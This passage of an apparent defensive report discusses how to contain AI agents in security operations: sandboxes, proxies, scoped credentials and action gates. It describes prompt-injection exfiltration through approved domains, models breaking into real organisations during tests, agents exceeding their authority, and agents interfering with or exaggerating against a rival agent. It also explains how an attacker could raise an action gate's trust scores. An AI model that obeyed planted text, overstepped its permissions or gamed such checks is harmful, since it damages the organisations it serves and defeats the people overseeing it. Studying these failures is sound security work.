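Shared folders have failed in other products too. Boxlite, a service for running untrusted code in small VMs, let users share a host folder as read-only. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42209 · Boxlite · Blox Lite* (2026) explains that versions before 0.9.0 applied the read-only setting inside the VM and also gave the code running there enough privileges to undo it. Hostile code could then alter the host's files, for example by planting a program for someone to run later. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) describes a flaw in another small-VM system that let an attacker who could change certain settings make the folder-sharing service expose the host's whole disk.

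Network rules can fail for the same reason as Boxlite's read-only setting. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin gained root inside Cowork's VM on Windows and used a second flaw to remove its network restrictions. Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That is a fair objection to calling it an escape, but the finding is still a good reason to enforce network rules outside the VM, where root in the guest can't change them.

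### Data that leaves by an approved route

A sandbox usually blocks all outbound traffic except through a proxy, a program that forwards requests to a list of approved destinations. Cowork's proxy had to allow Anthropic's own API, since the product can't work without it. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security company Prompt Armor used this route to steal files in January 2026. A document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list.

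Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything that anyone can do through it. It added a second proxy that accepts only requests with the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. An agent that gained root access in the VM might be able to bypass this proxy.

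The proxy can also have flaws. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains that the OpenAI models that later broke into Hugging Face escaped their sandbox by exploiting the service they were allowed to download software packages from. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the package service did, and the models made it fetch things for them.

The exit proxy and the folder-sharing service both carry out requests from code that may be hostile, using access that the code lacks, so either could become a confused deputy. A security review that covers only the hypervisor misses the software that failed in most of these cases. Anthropic reports the same pattern across its products, where the established isolation tools held and its own custom proxy failed.

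Designers can make the file-sharing service and the proxy safer by limiting what each one allows. The host should share a copy of one folder and enforce the read-only rule itself. A link inside that folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the sharing service must follow the link before checking whether the location is allowed. The proxy should approve particular operations, such as asking the model a question, and refuse others on the same domain, such as uploading a file.

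It also helps to keep anything worth stealing out of the sandbox. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so there was little to indicate an attack. Either keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the address with a proxy would have stopped every attempt.

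### Cyber tests with an open internet connection

Sandboxes sometimes have a way out because nobody has checked for one. AI developers test how well new models can hack by having them attack a simulated company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that runs such tests, left some of its test environments connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations as a result.

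Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It missed a fourth, from January, because it had overlooked another set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) brought the total to seven runs and described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other incidents as severe.

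The models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic at first took the models at their word when they described the real systems as part of a simulation. It now thinks some of them explained away good evidence that the systems were real. Better judgement by the models would have reduced the harm, but a SOC can't depend on it. Blocking internet access from the sandbox would have prevented all seven break-ins.

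Irregular's other customers had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at a company Meta didn't name. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies.

Irregular told Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that its case involved no sandbox escape, and Anthropic and OpenAI likewise describe an exit that was already open. These incidents are therefore strong evidence of careless configuration but no evidence about the strength of containers or VMs. News reports often call them escapes nonetheless. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, for example, says Gemini bypassed safeguards to reach the internet.

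It isn't clear how many there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular doesn't give a total.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so watching the models was a poor way to discover the open connection. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who watched 1,000 independent runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no incident. A program that tried to contact an outside address before the test began would have found the connection on the first run.

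Monitoring is still useful when a test needs internet access. The AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, and it later identified 19 events in which the models went beyond the test's scope. OpenAI reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

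Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer, how the environment was configured. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to block the internet by default, allow a connection only to the model's API, keep the API keys outside the sandbox and verify all this before each evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A SOC could adopt the same rules for any agent that handles malware.

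### An agent that reviews an untrusted library

In one of the break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package's code stole the company's credentials and sent them out, and the model used them to get into a database.

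The scanner had to handle hostile packages, but it didn't need useful credentials or unrestricted internet access. A SOC that wants an agent to review each new version of a library before developers install it can split the work between two small VMs, one for reading the library and one for running it.

A program outside both VMs downloads the library, records its hash and gives the reading VM a copy that the host keeps read-only. The agent can read that copy, the previous version and its own instructions. It can't see the developers' home folders, other projects, stored memories or any passwords.

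The agent is not allowed to run anything from the library in this VM. The VM's only network exit is a proxy that forwards questions to the model's API. The proxy adds the API key to each question as it leaves, so the key never enters the VM. It refuses file uploads, requests that carry a different key and requests for the provider to fetch web pages, because each could send data out through an approved domain.

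If the agent wants to run the library's tests, it sends the request to the second VM, which has no network connection. The SOC supplies the other packages the tests need from a store it has checked. A geocoding library like the one in Friendly Fire would normally contact a map service, so its tests need recorded replies. Some malware stays inactive when it can't reach its server, so the SOC may miss it here. A simulated network can trigger some of this malware without letting anything leave.

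Both VMs have limits on processor time, memory, disk space, the number of processes and how long a review can run. Without them, an archive that expands to fill the disk could stop the reviews of every other library. But an attacker could use the limits to stop the review of their own library, so a review that hits a limit should go to a person, as a refusal should.

Only a short report may leave the sandbox, in a fixed format that gives the verdict, the files concerned and the reasons. A program outside the sandbox checks the report's format and length. The reasons may still contain text written by the attacker, so the next agent or analyst should treat them as untrusted.

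Afterwards, the SOC destroys both VMs with their disks, memory and temporary tokens. If it reused them, one malicious library could alter the tools used to review the next one. The original library, its hash and the record of commands and attempted connections stay outside, where code in the VMs can't change them. When a review crashes or finds something suspicious, the SOC should copy the VM's disk, which may contain evidence, before deleting the VM.

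In this set-up, the attacker's program from Friendly Fire could still run, but it would find no credentials and could not send data out. The attacker could still persuade the agent to call the library safe. The developers would then install it on machines outside the sandbox that hold real credentials.

### Response agents and the CrowdStrike outage

A response agent can't have the same protection, because its job is to change things outside the sandbox. To isolate a laptop or stop a process on a server, it needs a connection to the EDR system, which has privileges on every machine. The SOC can sandbox the part of the agent that reads logs, block all connections except the one to the EDR system, and give the agent narrower credentials, which the next section covers. But if planted text causes the agent to isolate the wrong machine, the command still goes out through the EDR connection, which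 has to stay open.

Security software with this much access can cause great harm even when nobody attacks it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon EDR software a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained only new detection settings. One setting referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory it shouldn't have. The part of Falcon that processes these settings runs in the Windows kernel, where such an error stops the whole machine.

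CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing on restart before they could receive the correction. Staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the error, and the company had sent the update to all its customers at once. It has since begun releasing such updates gradually and given customers more control over when they receive them.

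In 2025 Microsoft also added a recovery feature to Windows for machines that repeatedly fail to start. The feature connects to the network from recovery mode and installs a fix, so staff don't have to visit each machine. Microsoft began to require security companies in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually and watch for problems. It also gave some of those companies a preview of a way to build security products that run outside the kernel, where a fault would be much less likely to crash Windows.

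Running EDR software outside the kernel protects against a crash, but not against a harmful command that the software executes correctly. An agent could still use it to disconnect every machine in the organisation. Gradual release applies to commands as well as updates, so the SOC could let an agent isolate a few machines and then make it wait until someone has checked the result. The SOC also needs a way to undo the isolation without the agent. EDR products usually keep their own connection open when they isolate a machine, so an analyst can reconnect it remotely. The SOC should test this before it lets an agent isolate anything.

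## Dividing access among agents, credentials and networks

A response agent's connection to the EDR system has to stay open, so the damage it can do depends mainly on what its credential permits. If the credential lets it isolate any machine, an attacker who hijacks the agent with planted text can do the same. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example in which a sandbox lets an agent send email, and planted text can get it to send confidential data in a plausible message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

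### What the account allows and what the task needs

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes this gap at supercomputing centres, where many research groups share the same machines. Researchers there have begun to ask agents why jobs failed, and the agents commonly work under the researchers' own accounts. If a researcher who belongs to two projects asks about a failed job in one of them, text planted in the job's log could lead the agent to read the other project's data. The system would allow this because the account has access to both.

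The usual controls don't record the task an agent was given. The login system verifies who the user is, file permissions determine what the account may open, and the scheduler records how much computing time the account used. The logs therefore can't show whether a command came from the user's request or from planted text. A SOC has the same problem when an agent investigates one phishing email with an account that can search every mailbox.

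Li is developing a benchmark called TaskBound to measure how often agents go beyond their task in this way. Each scenario will pair a task with an explicit policy on what it allows, and a fixed program will check whether the agent broke the policy. The planned scenarios include submitting jobs, opening files from other projects and silently changing the settings of a scientific analysis. The benchmark will record whether the agent finishes its task, whether planted text redirects it and whether a defence makes it less useful. Li published this plan in July 2026 without any results.

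In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks and deliberately gave them more access than each task required. In one illustration, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authority 19.2 per cent of the time, including 17.6 per cent of runs with malicious instructions and 23.5 per cent of runs with only ordinary pressures. More persuasive attacks might have reversed that order, but narrow access would clearly prevent some damage even without an attack.

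In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested how much narrow access helps. Five small models read planted text while handling files, calendars, email or payments. The test program saved each model's next request and sent it unchanged to the same tools under several credentials, so only the credential could explain a difference in the result.

The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. With a broad credential, 1,649 of these went through, or between 8.9 and 37.8 per cent of each model's valid decisions. With credentials limited to the actions and resources of the task, none did. The design almost guaranteed this result, because the same list of permitted actions defined both the credential and what counted as harmful. The experiment therefore confirms that the check works but doesn't show whether a SOC can write a good list.

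A smaller test used six tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad credentials and none of 24 with narrow ones. The agents completed the user's task in 5 runs with broad credentials and 6 with narrow ones, too few to tell whether narrow credentials made them less useful.

### A separate identity and a credential for one task

If ten agents share one account, the account needs the permissions of all ten, and nobody can tell from the log which of them acted. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) cites a case at Cline, which makes a coding tool. An agent that sorted incoming issues shared credentials with the system that published releases. Planted text hijacked the agent, which led to an unauthorised package being published for a tool with millions of users. If the agent had had its own identity without the right to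 publish, hijacking it would not have been enough to publish the package. Separate identities also let the SOC suspend one agent without stopping the others.

The SOC can narrow access further by issuing a new credential for each task. When an alert arrives, a service outside the agent creates a signed token that lists the agent, the alert, the permitted actions, the machines or records involved and an expiry time. Each tool checks the token before it acts.

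The expiry time mainly protects against theft, and it has to be very short to help much. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic that found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. A token that lasts an hour gives them plenty of time. Tying the token to a private key protects better, because the tool then also requires fresh proof that the sender holds the key. Hagverdiyev tested such a system on eight cases, including a stolen token without its key, and it handled all of them correctly.

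Tying the token to a key added no protection against planted text, because a hijacked agent holds both. That protection has to come from limits on actions and resources. An important limit is to separate read and write access. In Ghostjacking, an agent that read firewall logs also changed DNS records, which this separation would prevent. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes a survey that recommends the same separation for operations agents in general, letting the model gather evidence and draft a change but requiring something outside its control to apply it.

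### Whether permissions can follow each task

Kanchi doubts that organisations can do this at scale. They grant permissions by role and change them slowly, whereas assignments in a SOC may change every hour.

In Kanchi's experiment, two agents in a simulated SOC each owned one incident and needed the same escalation slot to resolve it in time. Their shared role let either one change the other's incident, for example by lowering its severity. Nobody planted any text, but each agent stood to gain if the other failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of the Claude runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs.

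Kanchi then added a program that refused any change to an incident the agent didn't own. This made the interference impossible, and neither model's runs had any more missed deadlines. The program in effect gave each agent permissions for its current assignment, without anyone rewriting the role. A SOC's ticket system usually records who owns each alert, so the SOC could do the same for simple assignments. This would be harder for an open-ended investigation, where nobody knows at the start which machines the agent will need to examine.

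This control did not prevent one kind of harm, in which an agent exaggerated the severity of its own incident to take the slot from the other agent. The program accepted the change because the agent owned the incident and was allowed to set its severity. This happened a few times. In one run that used a model instead of a program to check ownership, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline.

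Newer models may need less restraint. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 10 runs each of the most tempting version, where Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 9. However, the sample is small, and the newer models' stated reasons were mostly about harm and fairness rather than who owned the incident, so they might still make an unauthorised change that looked helpful.

### Different permissions for each agent

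An access policy can closely fit a task as a whole and still give an individual agent more access than it needs. If one agent reads suspicious material and another has to change a setting, a shared policy lets the first agent change the setting too.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested separate permissions with CapScope, a system that manages coding agents. Before any agent opens a file, a model proposes the permissions the task will need, based only on the user's request and the names of the project's files. A program turns the proposal into a fixed upper limit. When the main agent delegates a step, the program gives the receiving agent only a subset of those permissions. For example, the agent that runs the tests can't edit source code, so text planted in the test output can't get it to add a backdoor.

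The researchers planted instructions in five kinds of material during five small Python repairs:

| Permissions | Runs in which the planted action took place | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
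| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The general list barely helped because the planted actions were ordinary, such as writing to a project file. The fall from 33 to 3 is the best evidence here for dividing access among agents. The model still proposed the planted action in 34 of CapScope's runs, so most of the protection came from the permissions rather than the model's judgement.

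All three successful attacks came through a file of standing instructions for agents, which the main agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence how the main agent describes a step, and therefore which permissions it passes on. Where possible, a SOC should keep untrusted material away from any agent that hands out permissions.

Agents using CapScope took more than twice as long on average as unrestricted agents, partly because they kept retrying actions that it had refused. In two of the seven failed repairs, the upper limit left out a permission that the repair needed. The study used only one model. A SOC investigation could also involve far more steps than a small repair, with more chances for the limit to be wrong.

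### Network segments and management systems

A network segment is a group of machines that can reach other parts of the network only through connections the owner has approved. A SOC can put the agent that reads alerts in a segment that reaches only the model's API, and the program that blocks addresses in one that reaches only the firewall. An attacker then can't use a stolen firewall credential from the reading agent's machine. Segments are meant to stop the kind of spread that happened at Hugging Face, but they don't block bad requests sent over an approved connection, so narrow credentials are still necessary.

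The agent must also not be able to change the systems that control it, such as the service that issues its tokens, the network rules, its own instructions and its logs. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing controls on supercomputer agents because they rely on the machine they run on being secure. An attacker who takes over that machine, or the store that holds the credentials, also removes the controls.

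Some permissions give an agent indirect control over identities or the network. An agent that can add accounts to groups may be able to add itself to the administrators group. If the organisation keeps its firewall rules in a code repository and applies them automatically, an agent that can edit the repository can change the firewall. The SOC has to trace what each permission ultimately allows, and treat any that leads to identity or network control as access to a Tier-0 asset.

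### Designs that keep planted text away from decisions

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so their designs restrict what an agent can do.

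One of these designs has the agent fix its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Planted text can then change what a step produces but can't add a step. Another uses one model to read untrusted text without access to tools, and a second model that has tools but never sees that text. The simplest lets the model choose only from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results.

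A SOC can rarely plan every step in advance, because an investigator's next step depends on what they find. As a compromise, *TraceGrant* (2026) proposes letting material the agent reads after a task is approved fill blanks in that task, but only with values of the expected type from a permitted source. The material may not add a tool, widen the set of targets or increase the number of calls.

Debenedetti and colleagues developed the two-model design further in CaMeL (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

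1. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, a second model without tools extracts a value from it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels of the values involved and allows or refuses the call.

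The labels matter because a sound plan can still cause harm if it runs on bad data. If the plan is to block the source address of an alert, planted text might cause the second model to extract the payroll server's address instead. A policy that accepts only addresses from the SIEM's parsed source field would prevent the call.

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. That is a modest drop in exchange for a guarantee, but the drop could differ in a SOC because AgentDojo's tasks are things like booking travel and paying bills. Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL also depends on a trusted request from a user, whereas an alert often starts a SOC's agent with no user involved. The SOC would have to write a fixed request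 for each type of alert and keep the alert's own text out of it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025; reposted by Conffab, 2025) is easier to apply. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of three properties in any session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*). A response agent that reads logs has all three, so the SOC would have to supervise it or split it up.

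Evoke Security (2025) objects that relying on human interaction shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Another possible objection is that two properties are enough to do harm. The diagram in the repost labels every pair of properties "Safe", but in LevelBlue's test, reading untrusted logs was enough to make the assistant give an analyst the wrong source address. An agent that reads anonymous text and closes alerts could hide an intrusion without access to private data.

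The Rule of Two's limit also applies to one session at a time, but a false memory planted in one session can influence the next. An agent that passes therefore isn't necessarily safe, though the rule is a good way to find the most dangerous designs. Splitting an agent helps only if the parts don't pass along the attacker's words. Sentry's agent, for example, passed along the attacker's fix.

### The failed login with divided access

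A SOC could handle the failed login from earlier with two models and one ordinary program. One model, the reader, sees the whole alert, including the username with the planted text. It has no tools, and its answer must combine one of four categories (typing mistake, password guessing, text aimed at an AI, or unclear) with one of three confidence levels. The planted text can therefore affect only which of 12 possible answers the reader gives.

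The planner is a model that receives those two choices and facts from the SIEM: the alert's number, how many logins failed from that address in the past ten minutes, whether the account exists and whether any login succeeded. It never receives the username. It can file the alert, send it to an analyst or request a block.

The executor is an ordinary program that receives the alert's number, looks up the source address in the SIEM itself and blocks that address for one hour. It can't remove a firewall rule, change DNS records or isolate a machine.

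| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| The reader | Make an attack look like a typing mistake, or the reverse |
| The planner | File real attacks without action, or block any address that appears in a current alert |
| The executor | Block any address that the firewall lets its credential block, for an hour at a time |
| The SIEM or the systems that issue credentials and set rules | Falsify the facts that all three parts rely on, or give any part more access |

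Planted text can directly reach only the reader. If it makes the reader report a typing mistake with high confidence, the planner may file the alert. The reader's answer would be false but one it is allowed to give, much like the exaggerated severity in Kanchi's experiment. The SOC can reduce the risk with a fixed rule that sends an alert to an analyst when many logins fail or one succeeds, whatever the reader answers.

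Planted text could also make the reader exaggerate, so that the planner blocks the address. This usually hurts only the attacker, because an SSH login requires receiving the server's replies, which makes the source address hard to fake. But an attacker on a shared office or mobile network could get everyone else on it blocked for an hour.

With free text removed, an attacker would need another way to control the planner, such as a backdoor in its model. The backdoor that Pallakonda and colleagues studied responded to the date, which a planner might well receive even without free text. If the reader and the planner use the same model, one backdoor could affect both. The planner still can't invent a target, because it can name only an alert, not an address.

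To control the executor, an attacker would have to break into its machine or steal its credential. The firewall can limit the damage by rejecting requests to block the organisation's own addresses, or more than a set number of other addresses per hour. These limits have to be in the firewall because an attacker who controlled the executor could remove any limits set there.

This division also loses information. If the attempted username belongs to an employee who left last week, none of the reader's four categories covers that, so the planner can't take it into account. The analyst therefore needs to see the original log, shown as plain data next to the reader's answer. Each new type of alert needs its own categories and facts, so the design suits common alerts better than unusual intrusions.

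### Official guidance and the tests behind it

On 30 April and 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom announced joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies included CISA (2026), which helps protect US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, and the NSA (2026). According to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the 30-page guidance contains more than 100 recommendations. It lists excessive privileges and poor segmentation among the main risks.

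Much of its advice matches the measures above. According to InfoCom's *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026), each agent should have a verified, cryptographically secured identity, use temporary credentials and encrypt its communications, and people should approve high-impact actions. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies want organisations to start by using agents for low-risk tasks, and ideally to use them only for those. A SOC that lets an agent isolate servers is already using it for more than low-risk tasks.

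NIST, the US standards institute, is working more slowly on more detailed guidance. It publishes a large catalogue of security controls and is writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular uses of AI, one use at a time. It took comments until February 2026 on an outline for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). It also plans overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, according to its August 2025 concept paper. The agencies' guidance is more useful to a SOC that has to decide now, but finished overlays should be easier to audit because they will refer to specific controls that many organisations already use.

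A later article, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, describes ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents misbehave during training or evaluation, including confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. A CISA alert of 30 November 2026 covers attackers' agents. According to MeriTalk, the alert recommends least privilege, network segments and a separate, tamper-protected platform for logs. These measures would also limit a SOC's own agent if an attacker hijacked it.

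Experiments with AI agents support some of this advice much better than the rest. Narrow permissions have the most support, from studies by Hagverdiyev, Bouras and colleagues, and Kanchi, although all three studies used simulated tasks. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo support separating the model that reads from the one that plans. NIST also uses AgentDojo to test whether planted text can hijack an agent, but testing the model alone doesn't show whether divided access would contain the damage.

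The case for separate identities, network segments and protected logs comes from long experience with ordinary networks and from incidents like those at Cline and Hugging Face. Waiting for an experiment before giving an agent its own account would be unreasonable, since a separate account takes little effort to set up and makes the agent easier to investigate.

The evidence for human approval is weaker than the official advice suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that agents which consulted the user before completing a task exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. But the user in their tests was a program that refused every proposal outside the task, and a tired analyst with 50 requests waiting might approve many of them. The agents that asked may also have been more careful in general.

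## Checking each action before it runs

A response agent with its own account, a narrow credential and a separate network segment can still isolate the wrong laptop, because its job requires permission to isolate laptops. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake when nothing checks their decisions. Four models each handled 40 simulated intrusions, in which an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The agent had 15 steps to read logs and emails and, if it chose, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account.

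| Model | Incidents with a containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong containment action | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence about the target | Average step of the first containment action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

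The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took roughly three wrong actions for every seven right ones. Planted text can't account for most of the wrong actions, because even the most effective kind, which imitated ordinary security work, led to an action based on its contents in only 15 to 25 per cent of incidents. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them, and newer models may show more restraint. Still, these agents would have done a lot of damage without breaking any access rule.

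### What Agent-Lock checks

Addington designed the action gate Agent-Lock on the assumption that the agent will sometimes be wrong or hijacked. The agent can't send a command to a tool. It fills in a form with the type of action, the target, the reason, the risk, the evidence and a way to undo the action. The gate then compares the form with records that the SOC already keeps:

- The asset register grades machines from Tier-0 to Tier-3. A machine missing from it counts as Tier-0.
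- Change-control tickets show who has approved what work, and when. If a server is busy because of a scheduled backup, the ticket can stop the agent from killing the backup as suspected malware.
- Budgets limit how many disruptive actions the agent can take against a machine or an account in a given period. More than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds go to a person.
- A map of the network shows what the monitoring and login systems depend on. The gate blocks any series of actions that would cut one of them off.

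The last rule is needed because two actions that are harmless separately can do harm together. If a log collector has two network routes, closing either one is safe, but closing both stops the SOC from receiving the collector's logs. The gate therefore predicts the combined effect of each new action and the earlier ones.

These checks add 54 milliseconds on average, while GPT-4 took 2 to 5 seconds to answer. Only escalation to a person causes a significant delay.

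### The Tier-0 proof

Let *D* be the set of disruptive actions, such as isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user or changing access rules. Let *T* be the set of Tier-0 assets in the register. Agent-Lock's rule for an action *a* is:

if *a* ∈ *D* and target(*a*) ∈ *T*, then block *a*.

Under the assumptions given earlier, mainly a correct register and an attacker who can change neither it nor the gate, Addington claims that no allowed action can disrupt a Tier-0 asset. The argument is short:

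1. A manipulated log can change which action the model proposes, but not the register or the gate.
2. If the proposed action is in *D* and its target is in *T*, the rule blocks it, whatever the log contains or the model gives as its reason.
3. The tools run only what the gate allows, so no disruptive action aimed at a Tier-0 asset ever runs.

This proves slightly less than the claim, because an action aimed at something else can also disrupt a Tier-0 asset. For example, the agent might isolate a storage server that the domain controller needs. The proof assumes such cases don't occur, so a SOC that relies on it has to model these dependencies correctly.

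That is hard to do. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested automated defenders on a practice network of 37 virtual machines. At first, the defenders could remove user accounts, but the attacker usually took over the root account, and removing that broke the machine. The first version of a blocking action also stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what happened on it. Agent-Lock's network rule might not have caught this, because the log collector stayed reachable.

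Addington's sample code also covers less than the proof. It protects Tier-0 assets from isolation and shutdown, but not from the other two kinds of action in *D*. This gap would be easy to fix, but it shows why a SOC should test the code it runs even when somebody has proved the design correct.

### Fifty synthetic incidents

Addington built the test incidents from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of attack traffic, and wrapped the traffic in invented SIEM records. The incidents consisted of 20 real threats, 15 harmless oddities, 10 logs with planted text and 5 logs with spoofed evidence against internal machines. The agent handled each incident five times.

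| Result | No guardrails | Form only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong or destructive action on a harmless oddity | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong or destructive action on a hostile log | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock also rejected 6 per cent of valid actions. Correct responses fell from 98 to 94 per cent, but a difference of four runs in 100 could be chance. The form alone barely helped, because a hijacked model can fill it in correctly.

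None of the 75 hostile runs produced a violation, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 4.8 per cent if the runs were independent, or 22 per cent if repeating each incident added no information.

The violation rates without Agent-Lock are harder to interpret. No whole number of violations in 75 runs rounds to 22, 18, 14 or 10 per cent. The 18 per cent rate for the form alone is also hard to reconcile with a separate test, in which 8 of the 10 planted texts succeeded when Addington turned off the check on evidence. The figures would fit if the 22 per cent meant 11 of all 50 incidents. The unguarded agent would then have failed on 11 of the 15 hostile incidents, or 73 per cent, and Agent-Lock would have helped much more than the table suggests. This is only a guess, and the mismatch with the separate test could also come from how that test counted repeats.

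The experiment covered only the checks on single actions. Addington leaves long sequences of actions and out-of-date asset records for later tests.

### How an attacker could earn trust

The check on evidence matters most for machines below Tier-0, where the agent is allowed to act. Agent-Lock keeps a trust score τ between 0 and 1 for each combination of log source and field, and requires a high score before a disruptive action. When an incident is over, it updates the score:

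τ(new) = (1 − η)τ(old) + η*y*

Here *y* is 1 if the evidence proved good and 0 if it proved bad, and η sets how fast the score changes. Addington proves that a bad outcome can only reduce the set of actions the gate allows. But a good outcome can enlarge it. Suppose η is 0.1, the threshold is 0.8 and a browser-identification field starts at 0.5. An attacker could raise the field's score above the threshold by sending nine obvious attacks that the SOC correctly confirms, then plant false evidence in the field. An attacker could also lower the score of a good source. If that source starts at 0.95, two bad outcomes would make the gate reject its evidence.

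*One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar weakness in systems that admit a value without independent confirmation and let it influence what they trust later. It proposes waiting for several observations before admitting a value. For a SOC, those observations should come from different sources, because one attacker can easily supply several. Some fields, such as anything an anonymous visitor types, should have a fixed upper limit on their score.

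The sample code has a simpler problem. It takes the name of the evidence's source from the form the model filled in, so a hijacked model could name the EDR system when its evidence came from a username. The form also includes the log entry's number, so the gate should look up the entry and read the source from there.

### Tracing each value in a command

Nguyen (2026) tested a stricter rule on a deployed security system whose model reads logs and changes the firewall without a person's approval. Every value in a privileged command must come from a trusted field that a parser extracted, never from the model's free text. If the agent tries to block an address, the gate checks that the address appears in a trusted field, such as the alert's source field, and rejects it if it appears only in a planted sentence. CaMeL's labels serve a similar purpose, but this rule can be added to an agent without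 redesigning how it plans.

Nguyen calls the attack "actuator hijacking". In eight hostile scenarios, an undefended agent carried out three harmful actions, including blocking the network's gateway, but with the full defence it carried out none.

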